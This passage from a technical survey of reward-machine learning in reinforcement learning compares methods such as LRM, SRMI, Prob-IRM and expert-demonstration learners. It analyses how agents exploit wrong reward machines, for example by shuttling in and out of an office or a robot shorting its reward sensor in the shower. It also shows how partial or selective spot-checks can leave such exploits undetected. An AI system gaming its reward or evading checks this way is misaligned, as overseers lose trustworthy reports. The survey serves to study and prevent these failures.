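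To compare machines, LRM sums log |N| over every step of every stored trace, where N is the set of labels recorded for that step's machine state and label. A machine whose states store useful information about the past has smaller sets and a lower total. LRM replaces the old machine only if the new one has a lower total, and then trains a new policy from scratch.

The test runs on every step and doesn't need a reward, so it can improve the machine's memory before the agent first succeeds. It worked well in two of the three test worlds, where LRM came close to the optimal policy and several neural network methods made little progress.

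But a machine can pass this test and still be wrong about the reward. In an open building, the label after an eventless step can be {}, {c} or {o}, whether or not the agent has coffee, so each such step adds log 3 to the total for both the true two-state machine and a one-state machine that doesn't track whether the agent has coffee. With enough data the two machines have equal totals, so LRM does not favor the true one.

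LRM fills in the machine's rewards afterwards, using the average reward observed for each state and label. If the agent had coffee on one in ten of its office visits, the one-state machine outputs 0.1 for every visit. This reward is too high when the agent has no coffee and too low when it does, but LRM never revises the machine because no observed label contradicts its predictions.

This error may not lead to exploitation, because LRM trains the policy for the machine's current state on real rewards. False averages can affect the policy only in the version that uses QRM, through its extra updates for other machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues limit these updates by skipping any state in which the observed label is impossible according to the machine.

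The missing memory does more harm. In the example from Parac and colleagues, the agent should go left from its starting cell before it gets coffee and down from the same cell afterwards. With a one-state machine, it cannot tell the two situations apart, so its greedy policy cannot complete the delivery.

An extra event can solve the problem. Suppose the agent also detects g, the event that marks a delivery and that misled ISA in the earlier example. Then {o, g} can follow only if the agent has coffee, and {o} alone only if it doesn't. After an eventless step, the one-state machine has four possible next labels, while the two-state machine has three in each state. LRM therefore favors the two-state machine, which tracks whether the agent has coffee, because its total is lower.

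Toro Icarte and colleagues give a different example of the test's limits. A force pulls the agent downwards as it tries to reach a cookie, and a button switches the force off. Pressing the button makes some outcomes much more likely but does not change which labels are possible, so LRM may never learn to remember whether the force is on.

### How the tests compare

Of the learners covered earlier, Krug and Neider's symbolic method checks rewards as JIRP does, while Prob-IRM treats the automaton as wrong only when the average mismatch over many episodes is large enough.

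| Learner | Signal | When it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP; Krug and Neider | Rewards differ from the machine's outputs | End of each episode | Errors on sequences that the agent does not try |
| ISA | Automaton disagrees with the goal or dead-end flag | Every step | Size of the reward, and costs that don't end the episode |
| Gaon and Brafman | Answers to queries, and contradicting traces | During queries and ordinary training | Rewarded histories that the agent failed to produce in k attempts |
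| AFRAI-RL | Answers to queries, and contradicting traces | During queries and ordinary training | Sequences not produced within C episodes or later |
| Rens and colleagues | Answers to queries, contradicting traces, and an expert's target | During queries, after each inference and while following the policy | Better policies, once the machine's best policy meets the target |
| LRM | A label that the machine did not expect | Every step | Reward differences that don't change which labels can follow |
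| Prob-IRM | Average mismatch over many episodes | After a batch of episodes | Errors that affect too few episodes to raise the average |

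## Noisy labels and noisy rewards

JIRP and ISA discard a machine after a single mismatch. This is safe only if the agent records every event and reward correctly. When sensors misdetect events or rewards vary, even the true machine produces mismatches, and a learner that has to fit every trace also fits the errors.

Suppose the coffee detector misses a pickup and the agent then makes a real delivery. The trace shows five steps without an event, then the office label o with a reward of 1. The true machine outputs 0 on these labels, so JIRP stores the trace as a counterexample. Every later machine must then give a reward for reaching the office after exactly five eventless steps, even without coffee. The sensor error thus makes these machines overpredict reward, and an agent can exploit this by timing its walk. The first time it does so, the environment gives a reward of 0 for the same labels.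 No machine fits both traces, so the solver keeps trying larger ones forever.

One remedy is to let the learner leave some traces unexplained. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods that learn logical formulas from examples, describes the usual approach as minimising the share of examples that the formula misclassifies. A MaxSAT solver can do this by satisfying all the hard constraints, such as those that define a valid machine, and as many of the soft constraints, here the traces, as possible.

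However, traces that expose a real error can be as rare as sensor mistakes. If the detector misses one pickup in a hundred, the learner has to tolerate mismatches in about 1% of deliveries. It may then tolerate a false reward that the agent collects in 1% of episodes. A first delivery to the manager's office, which the agent might make once in 64,000 episodes, would look like a sensor mistake.

### Rewards that vary

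Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) deal with noisy rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. Their machines have ordinary states and transitions, but each output is a probability distribution over a bounded interval. In their Mining task, the agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market while avoiding traps. The reward is drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 for one ore and from 0.9 to 1.3 for the other.

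The learner has to know a bound ε_c on the noise in advance, equal to half the width of the widest interval (0.2 in Mining). A trace is a counterexample if, on any step i,

|r_i − E[d_i]| > ε_c,

where r_i is the reward received and E[d_i] is the mean of the distribution that the machine outputs. One mismatch can still refute the machine, but only if it is too large for noise to explain.

The learning algorithm, SRMI, stores every trace and keeps a separate sample of counterexamples. When a new counterexample arrives, SRMI first tries to repair H by shifting its outputs without changing its states or transitions. If no shift works, it searches for the smallest new machine, using JIRP's encoding with a tolerance of ε_c on each reward. It then sets each output's mean to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards recorded on that transition, ignoring traces that contradict the machine,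 and resets the q-functions.

In the coffee task, with a payment between 0.8 and 1.2 for each delivery, this could go as follows:

1. H starts with one state that always outputs 0. The first delivery pays 0.85, so SRMI raises the output on o to 0.85.
2. The agent reaches the office without coffee and receives 0. No single output is within 0.2 of both 0 and 0.85, so SRMI adds a second state.
3. A later delivery pays 1.15, which is 0.3 above the estimate. SRMI shifts the output to 1.0, and no later delivery can contradict it.

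The second step corrects an overprediction just as JIRP would. Noise does not delay the correction, because the false reward is much larger than ε_c.

Smaller errors could stay hidden, so the convergence theorem assumes that two output distributions have the same mean if a single interval of width 2ε_c can contain both. Mining meets this condition because its two price ranges together span 0.5, which is more than 2ε_c (0.4).

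A building where each delivery gives a reward between 0 and 10 would violate it. ε_c would be 5, so a one-state machine that outputs 5 for any office visit would be within ε_c of every possible reward, including the 0 for arriving without coffee. The machine would overpredict the reward for visits without coffee by 5, but no trace would ever be a counterexample. Since ε_c is a single number for the whole machine, one very noisy reward loosens the test everywhere.

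SRMI converges to a machine whose outputs have the correct means if the assumption holds, exploration stays constant, and episodes are as long as JIRP's theorem requires. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) give the proof in a longer version of the paper. As in JIRP's proof, the learner eventually stops changing the machine's states and transitions, and its estimates of the means then converge. Correct means are enough for an optimal policy because expected return depends only on the mean rewards.

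The midpoint is a fair estimate of the mean only when the noise is symmetric. For skewed noise, SRMI keeps two versions of the machine, one with midpoints for detecting counterexamples and one with averages for training the policy.

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a baseline that replays each counterexample several times, averages the rewards, and passes the result to JIRP's inference step. They ran each method ten times per task. In Mining, SRMI reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which used 20 replays. JIRP timed out while inferring larger and larger machines.

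In their other task, Harvest, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in order, while the state of the field changes at random and affects the reward. The agent rarely sees the same trajectory twice, so the baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples. SRMI learned the optimal policy and JIRP timed out again. All three methods did equally well on noise-free versions of both tasks.

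### Correcting the labels first

A wrong label can do more damage than a noisy reward, because it can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis et al.) shows that one false label can leave no machine consistent with the agent's experience, because the same sequence of labels can then lead to different rewards. In its example, the agent has to carry coffee to an office without entering a cell with an obstacle, and the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in an empty cell next to the office. A safe route through the empty cell, which earns 1, and a forbidden route through a real obstacle, which earns 0, can then both produce the labels coffee, nothing, obstacle, office.

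Verginis and colleagues keep JIRP's exact test and try to correct the labels. For each cell and event, the agent estimates the probability that the event is present there, updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each reading, and counts the event as present if the probability is at least 0.5. Suppose a detector fires with probability 0.8 when coffee is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and the initial estimate for an empty cell is 0.5. One false alarm raises the estimate to 0.8, so the agent mislabels the cell. Two readings without a detection then lower it to 0.2, which corrects the label.

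If labels changed after every reading, stored traces would soon be out of date. The algorithm therefore keeps two estimates. The working estimate supplies the labels for traces and q-updates, while the running estimate incorporates each new reading. After each episode, the algorithm measures how much the two differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

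If the distance reaches a threshold, the running estimate replaces the working one, and the learner discards H, the q-functions and the whole sample. It must discard the old counterexamples because their labels may be wrong, and a mislabeled counterexample could refute the true machine.

Verginis and colleagues saw few of these restarts when they tested the algorithm on 75 house floor plans, where the agent had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. The working estimate changed 1.6 to 6.6 times per run on average, depending on the sensor model, and the median run converged after 40,000 to 49,000 steps. Without label updates, the median was about 190,000 steps, excluding 12 floor plans on which inference took unreasonably long.

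In an office task, an agent with a detector that was always wrong did as well as one with a perfect detector, with a median of 776,000 steps for each. The agent knew the detector's error rates, so it could reverse the readings.

Once all the working labels are correct, the method is ordinary JIRP, and a single mismatch again refutes the machine. Getting the labels right requires events to stay in the same place, so that repeated visits can average out the sensor's errors. Parac and colleagues point out that tracking repeated visits is difficult in continuous environments such as WaterWorld.

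### How Prob-IRM decides to relearn

Prob-IRM works with labels that remain uncertain. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. It used tables of q-values and ran only in gridworlds. The 2026 version trains a neural network policy and also handles continuous environments.

Each label in Prob-IRM lists the probability of every event. Even with a good detector, a detection of a rare event remains doubtful. In an example from Parac and colleagues, coffee is available in 2 of 108 cells, and the detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it detects coffee, the probability that coffee is present is only 0.65, because false alarms from the other 106 cells make up about a third of all detections.

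The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the machine. The machine for the coffee task with breakable decorations has four states: no coffee, coffee, success and failure. After one detection, the belief is about 0.35 for no coffee, 0.65 for coffee and almost 0 for the other two. The policy receives these probabilities as input.

A simpler method treats an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that this failed whenever a label error was large enough to cross the threshold. Parac and colleagues tested this method with detections that were 80% certain. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent could not learn a machine.

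Prob-IRM assumes that the environment reliably reports whether an episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. At the end of the episode, it computes a cross-entropy error:

error = −ln(probability that the belief gave to the actual outcome).

Suppose the office detector is perfect and the agent reaches the office with a belief of 0.65 that it has coffee, and therefore that the delivery will succeed. If the delivery succeeds, the error is −ln 0.65 ≈ 0.43. If the coffee detection was a false alarm, the episode is unfinished. The agent's belief in that outcome was 0.35, so the error is −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.05. The machine is correct in both cases, so a large error in one episode does not show that the machine is wrong.

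Prob-IRM therefore relearns only when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold β, set to 0.6. It also has two safeguards:

- After each relearning, a warm-up period requires a minimum number of episodes before the next one.
- A new machine replaces the current one only if it has a better score. The score adds the machine's length to the penalties for the examples it fails to explain, and lower is better.

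Parac and colleagues varied β from 0 to 2 on the task of delivering both coffee and mail, and performance hardly changed. They attribute this to the score check, which blocks replacements that don't improve the fit.

To create examples for the learner, Prob-IRM samples each noisy trace ten times, including each event with its estimated probability. A pickup with probability 0.65 appears in an average of 6.5 of the ten samples. Prob-IRM merges identical samples and adds up their penalties, so the penalty for ignoring a recurring pattern is larger than for ignoring an isolated glitch. The learner also gets the examples generated from the previous machine.

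### What an average can hide

Suppose H rewards every office visit, and the agent arrives without coffee. If the belief in success is 0.99 and the environment marks the episode as unfinished, the error is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If all other episodes have no error, the average exceeds 0.6 once about 13% of episodes end this way. An agent that trains on H's reward will soon do this in most episodes, so Prob-IRM should detect the problem shortly after the warm-up. A false success that occurs in only 5% of episodes adds just 0.23 to the average and can persist.

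The penalties can also make the learner ignore rare evidence. In the experiments, they total 3,200 points, and the learner drops any example with a penalty below 2. If all three outcomes occur and carry equal weight, a trace must make up roughly 0.2% of the examples with its outcome to influence the learner. A smaller total makes the learner more tolerant. With 100 or 200 points, Parac and colleagues got machines too simple to solve the coffee and mail task reliably. Larger totals gave better performance but more variation between runs.

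An agent could also collect false reward when the machine is correct, because the belief update treats every reading as new evidence, even when the agent has not moved. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent stays on a cell where the label gives coffee a probability of 0.65. After two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises to 0.96 without any new information.

If the detector consistently mistook a vending machine for the coffee machine, the agent could wait beside it, walk to the office, and collect about 0.96 of the reward for a delivery. The error for that episode would be high, about 3.2, but relearning would not correct the labels that caused it. Parac and colleagues found that this problem had little practical effect in their experiments. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a belief update that accounts for the dependence between labels over time was much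 more robust to label errors.

### Results at three levels of noise

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with a correct handcrafted machine that used the same belief tracking, and with a recurrent policy, which is a neural network with its own memory and no reward machine. Noise affected only the sensor for the first event in each task, or both the coffee and mail sensors when the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order.

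A sensor confidence of 0.8 means that a detection is right 80% of the time. For an event that occurs in 2 of 108 cells, a detector must be about 99.5% accurate to reach that confidence.

| Task | Prob-IRM at confidence 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | Matches the handcrafted machine at all three, but learns more slowly | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never succeeds consistently |
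| Office: coffee and mail | Comparable to the handcrafted machine at all three | Good at 1.0, even worse with noise than on coffee | Fails |
| Office: A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, degrades at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | Fails |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue in order | Close to the handcrafted machine at all three | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
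| WaterWorld: red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handcrafted machine at all three | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at all three | Fails even at 1.0 | Makes no progress |

ISA failed on the four-colour task without noise because the experiment passed it all the conflicting examples from an iteration at once, and its solver timed out.

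The results under noise support Prob-IRM as a complete system, but they don't show how much harm exact fitting did by itself. ISA also tracked its current state from raw detections, so a missed event could have misled its policy even if it had learned the correct machine.

Prob-IRM's weaker result on the four-location task at 80% confidence came from one difficult seed, but longer tasks were harder in general. At that confidence level, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, but their performance began to drop at four and was far worse at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free successful trace falls exponentially with the length of the task. Counting only the required detections, this chance is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 for three locations and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for five, and false alarms elsewhere lower it further.

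Inference also took up more of the training time when there was noise. On the four-location task, its average share was 0.2% without noise and 27% at a confidence of 0.8, with a maximum of 75%.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. Each step added a small probability of a false success, and over a long episode these probabilities accumulated until the handcrafted machine ended the episode early. They accumulated more slowly in the learned machine. So the machine that is correct for true labels is not always the best one to train on when labels are noisy.

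### Relearning that never settles

Prob-IRM's tolerance for unexplained traces also allows the endless cycling mentioned earlier. In Parac and colleagues' example, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, a transition counts for 6 points, and the two kinds of success share 10 penalty points.

The agent first goes to A, so Prob-IRM learns a machine that accepts only A. After one visit to B, the penalty for rejecting either kind of success is 5. Lower scores are better, and the A-only and B-only machines both score 6 + 5 = 11, while the correct machine scores 12, so Prob-IRM keeps its current machine. After a second visit to B, the penalties are about 3 for rejecting A and 7 for rejecting B. The A-only machine now scores 13 and the B-only machine scores 9, so Prob-IRM switches to the B-only machine. Further visits to A then give the A-only machine the lower score again.

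| Machine learned | Successes at A so far | Successes at B so far | Penalty for ignoring A | Penalty for ignoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| B only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| A only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B only | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A only | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B only | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

(The example leaves out a machine with no transitions, which would score 10 and sometimes tie with or beat both of these. The correct machine would still lose, with its score of 12.)

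Under JIRP or ISA, one success at each place would permanently rule out both wrong machines, because every later machine has to fit both traces. With finite penalties, a later machine can fail to explain a trace that an earlier one explained, so a rejected machine can return. ISA's guarantee of finitely many relearnings depends on rejected machines not returning, so finite penalties remove it. Infinite penalties would restore the guarantee, but the learner would again have to fit every sensor error.

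Parac and colleagues give two reasons to expect endless cycling to be rare. First, later switches need far more new traces than early ones. Penalties round to whole numbers, so Prob-IRM changes machines only when the neglected place leads by about 11 successes to 9, and the totals needed grow exponentially from one switch to the next. Second, a trained policy tends to repeat a narrow set of routes, which stabilises the proportions.

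The example also uses an unusually small penalty total. With the experiments' total of 3,200 points and the same transition cost, the learner would choose the correct machine unless one kind of success made up less than about 0.2% of the total.

Even if the cycling stops, the final machine may be wrong. An agent that has settled on the A-only machine keeps going to A, and its successes there give no evidence that B would also count. This does no harm if A and B are equally close. If B is closer, the agent keeps taking the longer route, and its exploratory visits to B may be too rare to change the machine.

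## When the reward is unobserved or is itself wrong

Noise makes a mismatch weaker evidence that H is wrong, but no mismatch can occur at all unless the rewards in the trace come from a source other than H. An agent may never have such rewards, may lose them after training, or may see them in only some episodes. It may also see a reward on every step, but one that doesn't reflect what its designer wanted, and refinement then leads to the wrong goal.

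### Comparing the machine with itself

JIRP compares H's predictions H(λ) with the recorded rewards ρ. A single line in Xu and colleagues' episode pseudocode determines where ρ comes from. JIRP records the rewards that the agent observes in the environment, while plain QRM, which assumes a correct machine, uses the machine's own output σ(v, ℓ) as each reward.

Suppose someone runs JIRP with H's outputs as the rewards because no others are available. On each step, H reads the label ℓ, outputs σ(v, ℓ) and moves to δ(v, ℓ), and the agent records the output as its reward. The sequence of these outputs is H(λ), so ρ = H(λ) on every trace, however wrong H is. JIRP therefore never finds a counterexample, so it never changes H.

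The convergence proof fails at one step. An agent with constant exploration still eventually produces every attainable trajectory, including those on which H and the true machine A disagree, but the traces no longer contradict H, so longer episodes or more exploration cannot help. Q-learning still converges, but to the best policy under H, so if that policy is an exploit, further training brings the agent closer to it.

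For example, the one-state coffee machine outputs 1 for any office visit. The agent starts in the corridor next to the office, without coffee, and keeps stepping in and out of the office. As before, all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Office visit without coffee | H's prediction | Recorded reward | Real reward | Estimate for entering the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
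| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3rd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| In the limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.26 |

With observed rewards, the first visit would have produced a counterexample, and the estimate would have stayed at 0. Here the agent can make 500 visits in a 1,000-step episode without producing a mismatch.

The agent also learns to avoid coffee, because a real delivery ends the episode. An untrained agent sometimes delivers coffee by accident, so training lowers its real return while raising its return under H. (A learner such as ISA could get a clue from episodes that end early, but JIRP compares only rewards.)

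The test needs independent data, whatever the policy trains on. With such data, it can find errors in H even if the policy trains on H's outputs. Prob-IRM, for example, trains its policy on the machine's reward but checks the machine against an outcome that the environment reports.

### When the reward stops after training

A simulator or laboratory sensor may supply the reward during training, and nothing replaces it after deployment. If H is already correct on every attainable label sequence and the environment stays the same, the agent loses nothing by no longer observing the reward. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the agent keeps learning.

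Suppose the coffee machine switches off after one cup during training, as in the earlier example, so JIRP ends with machine 2, which rewards repeat coffee visits. At the new site, the coffee machine stays on.

An agent with a fixed policy still fetches its coffee and walks to the office, but one that keeps learning from H's outputs can learn to push against the wall beside the coffee machine instead. Each push leaves it on the same cell, and H counts another visit. This is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under H, compared with 0.81 for an office three moves away. With a working reward sensor, the first push would have refuted machine 2, but without one the agent can keep pushing indefinitely.

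It is therefore safer to stop policy learning when the reward observations stop, but the agent can then no longer adapt if, for example, the office moves.

### Checking only some episodes

Someone may also measure the real reward in a random fraction f of episodes, while the agent trains on H's outputs in the rest. Suppose the agent exploits H in a way that produces a mismatch in every exploiting episode. The first detection comes in the nth such episode if nobody checked the previous n − 1 and somebody checks this one. That has probability (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ f, so the expected number of exploiting episodes up to and including the first detection is

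Σ n (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ f = 1/f.

| Fraction checked | Average number of exploiting episodes until detection | Number that gives a 50% chance of detection | Number that gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

If only a share p of the agent's episodes contain a mismatch, the average delay grows to 1/(fp) episodes. Let G be the largest possible excess of predicted over real return in one episode. The earlier bound gives p ≥ (J_H − J_A)/G, so the average delay is at most G / (f · (J_H − J_A)). Each episode adds J_H − J_A to the false return on average, so the expected total before detection is at most G/f. A slight exploit can last longer than a severe one, but it adds less false return per episode. The bound on the total holds even if the policy changes between episodes.

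For the agent shuttling in and out of the office, G is about 5.3. If 1% of episodes are checked, the agent collects about 530 units of discounted false return on average before anyone finds the error.

One detection may not be enough, because the next machine can also be wrong. In the run described earlier, JIRP went through three machines that overpredicted reward before it reached the true one. At f = 1%, an agent that exploited all three would need about 300 exploiting episodes in total.

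The calculation assumes that the choice of episodes to check does not depend on what the agent does. If a supervisor checks only episodes in which the agent picks up coffee, the supervisor never checks the shuttling agent. A supervisor can also shorten the delay by checking the episodes with the highest predicted returns. If one episode in ten exploits H and these have the highest predicted returns, checking 1% of all episodes covers 10% of the exploiting ones. The average delay then falls from 100 exploiting episodes to 10.

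Such selection would not help find underpredictions, which are hard to find even with random checks. If one episode in 100 is checked, an agent that carries coffee to the manager's office by chance once in 64,000 episodes would do so in a checked episode once in 6.4 million.

The learner must also keep H's outputs out of its evidence. JIRP does this automatically, because it stores only counterexamples, and a trace with H's own rewards is never one. SRMI, Corazza and colleagues' method for noisy rewards, records every trace and uses the recorded rewards to correct the machine's outputs. It would have to leave out the unchecked episodes, or it would treat H's predictions as evidence for H.

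### When the observed reward is wrong

Even when the agent observes a reward in every episode, that reward can differ from what the designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats design mistakes, sensor faults and tampering as one problem. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which the designer wants the agent to maximise. A corruption function C_s turns the true reward into the observed reward, R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

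In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. Averaging repeated readings helps against random noise, but it does not help here because the sensor gives the same false reading every time the robot is in the shower.

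JIRP's counterexamples come from observed rewards, so under the conditions of its theorem it converges to a machine that predicts R̂. In the boat race, that machine would correctly predict the points for every target, so no trace would contradict it. Refinement can even replace a better machine. If a designer supplies an initial machine that rewards only finishing the race, the first target the agent hits produces a counterexample, and JIRP infers a machine that rewards hitting targets.

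Without some assumption about the corruption, no learner can solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues define regret as how much less true reward an agent gets than an optimal agent that knows the environment. They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with a mirror environment that replaces each true reward r with 1 − r. The mirror environment's corruption function reverses this change, so an agent observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves identically. The true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 on every step, so an agent that earns a total true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one environment earns 10 in the other.

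Everitt and colleagues then make the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even so, they construct cases with two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For n = 100, the regret is 0.99 per step, and the maximum reward per step is 1.

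An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best. But an environment where that state is the worst could produce the same observations, so the agent cannot tell which environment it is in.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from the corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, where the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states.

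They illustrate this with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Suppose the agent gets a report in each state, and both reports give the first state a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. At least one report is reliable, so the rewards must be 0 and 1. An ordinary agent in each state observes only that state's own reward, which reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1).

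More generally, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. Without a safe state, it takes a majority vote of the observations. A careful laboratory evaluation is one safe source. For a reward machine, this would mean judging the agent's label sequences separately from the sensor that produced ρ, which would introduce human judgement.

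If no such source exists, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less strictly. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If a share x of states is corrupt and the threshold is suitable, its average regret under the easier conditions above is at most 1 − (1 − √x)². For x = 0.1%, this is about 0.06.

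JIRP's ε-greedy exploration gives no such protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with two states, one with an accurate reward and one with a corrupt reward that looks slightly better. Nearly all of the many available actions lead to the corrupt state. An ε-greedy agent spends almost all its time there, while a quantilising agent chooses each state half the time.

The bound for quantilisation requires many states with high rewards, so it does not apply to the coffee task, where almost every step earns 0. If only one kind of behaviour appears to earn anything, choosing randomly among the high-reward options still selects that behaviour.

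### Learning the machine from an expert's behaviour

A learner without any rewards can instead watch an expert perform the task. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a method that learns a reward machine from visual demonstrations, without predefined events or knowledge of the reward. An agent can then train on this machine, but if nothing measures the real reward during training, the machine is effectively frozen and any error in it remains.

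Demonstrations can still rule out many wrong machines in advance. Shehab and colleagues' method for partially observed optimal policies assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions and which events occur in each state. It also assumes an upper limit on the number of machine states. For each cell and each attainable label sequence up to some length, the learner knows the probabilities of the expert's next actions.

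The expert must behave optimally for an objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus makes the expert try every action occasionally. Without it, an optimal expert in the coffee task would always produce the sequence c o, and nobody would learn what it does after reaching the office without coffee.

The method relies on the fact that the expert's action probabilities depend only on its cell and the state of the true machine. If these probabilities differ in the same cell after two label sequences, the sequences must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. "Conflicting pair" is a clearer name here because both sequences do occur, unlike the negative examples discussed earlier.

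In the coffee task, conflicting pairs rule out most of the wrong machines. Consider how the expert usually acts in the cell to the right of the coffee machine, where the agent starts:

- Before any event, it goes left to get coffee. After c, it goes down towards the office. These two histories conflict, so one state is not enough.
- After o, it still goes left. The sequences o and c conflict, which rules out machines 5 to 8, where both lead to v₁.
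- After c c, it still goes down. This conflicts with the empty sequence, which rules out machines 3 and 4, where a second coffee visit leads back to v₀.

Only machines 1 and 2 remain. They have the same transitions but differ in whether a repeat coffee visit earns a reward. To determine the rewards, Shehab and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. Under machine 2, an optimal agent would usually push against the wall beside the coffee machine. The expert does not, so machine 2 is wrong. The learner has identified the true machine's transitions and ruled out machine 2's false reward without observing any rewards.

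As in JIRP, a SAT solver finds the smallest machine that fits. On the four-room patrol, it took 0.81 seconds to satisfy 7,264 conflicting pairs. All six machines it found were the same as the true one except for the names of the states. This run used the prior knowledge that repeating an event immediately has no further effect. Without that knowledge, the solver had 168,341 pairs to satisfy and took about 7 seconds.

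The method cannot separate machine states in which the expert behaves identically, such as success and failure in the block-stacking task described earlier. The true machine for that task has four states, but Shehab and colleagues found that a machine with three also fits the behaviour.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of this work, extends the results to a finite set of demonstrations and applies the method to a robotic arm and to data from experiments with mice.

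### Learning from positions alone

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner can detect events. The learner observes only the sequence of environment states, such as grid cells, and must infer both the machine and which cells belong together as "room A" or "pickup point". It is still given the environment's dynamics and the expert's action probabilities after every history up to some length.

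Two routes now form a conflicting pair if they end in the same cell but the expert acts differently after one than after the other. There are far too many routes to use them all. On a version of the four-room patrol, routes of up to nine steps produced about 414 million conflicting pairs.

The 2026 method therefore starts with short routes, collects the machines that fit them, and selects further questions as follows:

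1. It samples some of the remaining candidate machines and generates pairs of longer routes.
2. It looks for pairs that about half of the sampled machines send to the same state and the other half send to different states.
3. It looks up the expert's action probabilities after each of the two routes.
4. If these differ, it discards every candidate that sends both routes to the same state.

If the expert acts the same way after both routes, the method discards nothing, because different machine states can call for the same action.

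| Patrol task | Longest routes | Conflicting pairs | Memory for the pairs | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 9 steps | 414 million | 24.76 GB | 7,186 seconds |
| Selected pairs | 13 steps | 292,000 | 0.147 GB | 3,545 seconds |

Both approaches recovered the true transitions and the correct grouping of cells, up to renaming. The selective method, sampling 200 candidates at a time, reached this result by depth 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates at that depth.

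The second task was to carry items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With 100 sampled candidates, all 15 trials succeeded by depth 12, while random choice had made no useful progress by depth 20.

Shehab and colleagues call their work a foundation rather than a complete practical solution. It covers only small, discrete environments and assumes exact knowledge of the expert's behaviour, which a real learner would have to estimate from examples.

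### Whether these methods would notice an exploit

A conflicting pair can refute a machine much as a reward mismatch can, and the expert's behaviour does not depend on H. These learners therefore have a real test, unlike JIRP without observed rewards. But they test the machine against the expert's behaviour, while an exploit appears in the behaviour of the agent that trains on the finished machine.

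Suppose that agent repeatedly enters and leaves the office without coffee. Its episodes contain its own moves and H's rewards, and nothing in them refutes H. Refuting H would require asking what the expert would do after the same history. The 2026 method allows such queries, but it uses them to distinguish between candidate machines and stops once the remaining candidates differ only in names. It does not monitor the agent that trains on the resulting machine.

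This may not matter in the original environment. If the assumptions of the 2025 theorem hold, the learned machine has the same optimal policy as the true machine. The randomness bonus makes this policy unique, so an agent that fully optimises the same objective behaves like the expert. Because the expert is assumed to be optimal under the true reward, such an agent cannot be exploiting the machine's errors.

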